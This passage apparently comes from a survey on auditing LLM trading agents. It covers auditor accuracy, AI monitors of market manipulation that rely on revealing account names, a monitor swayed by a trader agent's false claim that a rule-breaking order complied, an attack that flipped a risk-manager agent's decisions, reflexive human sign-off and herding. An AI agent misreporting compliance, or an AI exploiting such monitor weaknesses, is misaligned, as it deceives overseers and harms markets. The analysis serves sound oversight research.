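GPT-6 Pro's average of about 94% is close to the human figure, but two of the four results are less impressive than they look. For key facts, the models were given a list of the important facts, and people had already done the hardest part by compiling it. The models also saw a few labelled examples with reasons.

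For continuity with the previous trade, nearly all the trades passed. A reviewer who passed every one of them without reading it would have agreed with the final labels 92.6% of the time, the same as GPT-6 Pro. A better measure of finding rare problems is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real problems, and recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer flags. GPT-6 Pro's F1 for continuity gaps was 0.44, compared with 0.69 for GPT-6 Astra, though Pro scored higher on the other three checks. An auditor relying on a model should therefore look at its results for each check rather than its average.

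Zhao and colleagues used software to check whether the trades in LIVEMACE followed the written rules, and they used a language model to rate the agents' explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 for following the rules and 0.62 for its explanations, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. The choice of auditor model can also change the result, as it did for LIVEMACE's ranking on memory use.

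### Surface cues and persuasive explanations

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from testing models as monitors of market manipulation. Each model saw a short series of invented trades and had to decide whether a marked trade belonged to a manipulation scheme. The test had two versions with identical trades, but the account names hinted at their owners' roles in one and were neutral in the other.

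| Monitor | F1 with revealing names | F1 with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The models had relied partly on the names, and a real manipulator is unlikely to use such revealing ones. Half the marked trades belonged to schemes, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 66.7%. With neutral names, two of the four models scored lower than that. A simple statistical classifier scored 89.2% on the same evidence, but it had learned from 900 labelled examples, while the language models had none. A firm that has labelled cases should try such a classifier before paying for a language model.

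Explanations can mislead a monitor too. Luo and colleagues also gave the models 256 orders from a simulated trader, half of which broke a rule or exceeded the account's resources. Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when given only the rules, the account and the order. It approved 19 when also given the trader's explanation. With an explicit instruction to check the order, it approved 2. The other three models showed no clear effect, so the problem may depend on the model.

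One of the trader's explanations shows why a reader might be persuaded. The trader wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but it still submitted an order to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every constraint.

Every bad order that the monitors approved involved cash, holdings or borrowing. The day 20 sale is the same kind of error, so a language model might well approve it. Software should therefore do the arithmetic, and the model should assess everything else before receiving the agent's rationale.

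### Independence and deference

Ren and colleagues propose that an LLM auditor be able to read the records but not change them or the agent. Every finding must cite the records that support it, and a person must sign off. The auditor should also run on a model from a different family than the agent's, because two copies of one model tend to miss the same errors. If the agent misread a forecast as realized profit, a copy of it may misread it the same way, and its approval would then add almost no assurance. Using a different family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different vendors can still miss the same errors if they learned from similar text.

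The proposal is so far only a design. Ren and colleagues suggest testing it with planted faults too and seeing which faults the auditor finds that simpler software misses.

Human sign-off also protects less than it seems to, because people who supervise a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. Hsu and colleagues treat this as measurable. If people are supposed to approve an agent's actions, the log should show them taking time over approvals, changing some proposals and rejecting others. If they approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A firm can also insert harmless but clearly wrong proposals, block the resulting actions, and count how many of these proposals the reviewers notice.

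The same test works for people who sign off on an LLM auditor's findings. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The audit report should refer the reviewer to the broker's confirmation or the stored article, because a reviewer who reads only the model's summary is mostly checking how well it is written.

### Finding the fault in a team of agents

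If an analyst agent misreads a headline and a trader agent places the order, the audit has to establish which of them went wrong and when. Ren and colleagues report that the best method tested on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents in tasks outside trading, identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the failures and the decisive step in only 14.2%. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models may do better, but an auditor should still check a model's answer about which agent went wrong and when.

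To repair the damage, the auditor may need to know the exact step that went wrong. Knowing that the analyst was at fault does not tell the auditor which of its messages were false, and therefore which trades to review. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* shows how much can depend on one member of the team. Attackers who manipulated the risk manager reversed its decision on 95.5% to 98.9% of the days on which an attack was possible. Teams that decided by majority vote failed once the attackers controlled most of the voters.

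Linked records of the messages each agent received are better evidence than the transcript of the agents' debate, which contains only what each agent wrote. An auditor who suspects that a particular message caused a problem can confirm it by correcting the message and rerunning the team from that point.

### Assurance levels

Someone who reads that an agent "passed an audit" needs to know who tested it and how. Hsu and colleagues propose reporting this in a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile. The profile states that the agent works reliably within four boundaries: how much it does without a person, the setting it works in, the actions it may take, and the controls around it. The evidence for each boundary is assigned one of three levels.

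| Level | Who tests the agent | What the firm can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Nobody; the firm compiles its documents and settings | This is what we believe we are running |
| 2, validated | The firm, in its own environment | We found no critical control failure in our tests |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor, in the same environment | Someone other than us ran the tests and found the same |

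The overall level is the lowest of the four. For example, if outsiders have verified the agent's permitted actions but the firm has only described its controls, the Profile is at Level 1. Each Profile also has minimum requirements. If a critical one is not met, the firm cannot issue the Profile, however good the average results are.

A separate mark shows whether the agent has been benchmarked in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios. The results can be compared between firms, but the benchmark does not raise the level because the test environment differs from the one in which the agent trades.

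The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the agent. A Level 1 Profile of the fictional agent could list a reconciliation program that the firm had installed but which mishandled partly filled orders. A Level 2 test would reveal this fault only if it included such an order, and an independent assessor who ran the same test without one would also miss it. Readers should therefore look at the list of tested situations as well as the level.

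A Profile expires after a fixed time, or earlier if the firm makes a significant change, such as adding riskier actions, removing a critical control or switching to a model that may behave differently. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to hosted models, which providers can change without notice. The proposal is still a working draft and does not specify how many test runs are enough. The sampling calculations above are one way to choose that number.

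### Examining many agents together

Agents that each pass an audit can still be dangerous as a group, for example if they all sell the same shares on the same day. A single firm's records cannot show this, so a supervisor has to compare trades across firms. Ren and colleagues point to a measure that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced in 1992 for human fund managers. For one stock in one period,

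herding = |b − p| − the average |b − p| expected by chance.

Of the agents that traded the stock, b is the share that bought it, and p is the share of buyers across all stocks in the period. If ten agents trade a stock and nine of them buy, while purchases and sales are equally common across all stocks, the difference between b and p is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the ten agents had each decided by tossing a coin, their share of buyers would differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. Subtracting this from 0.4 gives a herding measure of 0.28. The supervisor then averages this measure over many stocks and periods.

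No study in the survey by Ren and colleagues had applied this measure to live trading by agents. It could be applied in public contests that record trades on a blockchain, which removes the need to rely on the agents' own reports. Because the measure ignores the size of trades, a supervisor should also calculate how closely the agents' positions move together.

The most direct comparison with people is *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee. They repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its financial professionals with four language models. Participants traded an asset that would turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. In the first version, following one's own signal was always the best choice. In the second, the price reacted slowly to others' trades,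 so following the other traders was sometimes the better choice.

| Share of decisions | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models herded less than people, partly because they ignored useful information. In the second version, following the crowd would have been more profitable in about 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did it. In one case, the price was 62 after mostly purchases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a bad signal, calculated that the asset was worth 30, and concluded that it should sell. If it had also taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83. When the prompt guided the models towards the most profitable choice, they herded in 47% of decisions. Their low rate of herding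 therefore depends on instructions that any owner can change.

Hansen and Lee conclude that trading by AI could make markets less prone to bubbles. That may be too hopeful. The models they tested are now old, and each trader in the experiment had a private signal, whereas real agents often read the same news and many run on the same few models. Real agents could therefore all buy at once without reacting to each other's trades. The herding measure would be high then too, because it cannot distinguish copying from a common cause. A supervisor who knows which model each agent runs on can partly separate the two by checking whether agents on the same model trade more alike than agents on different models given the same information.
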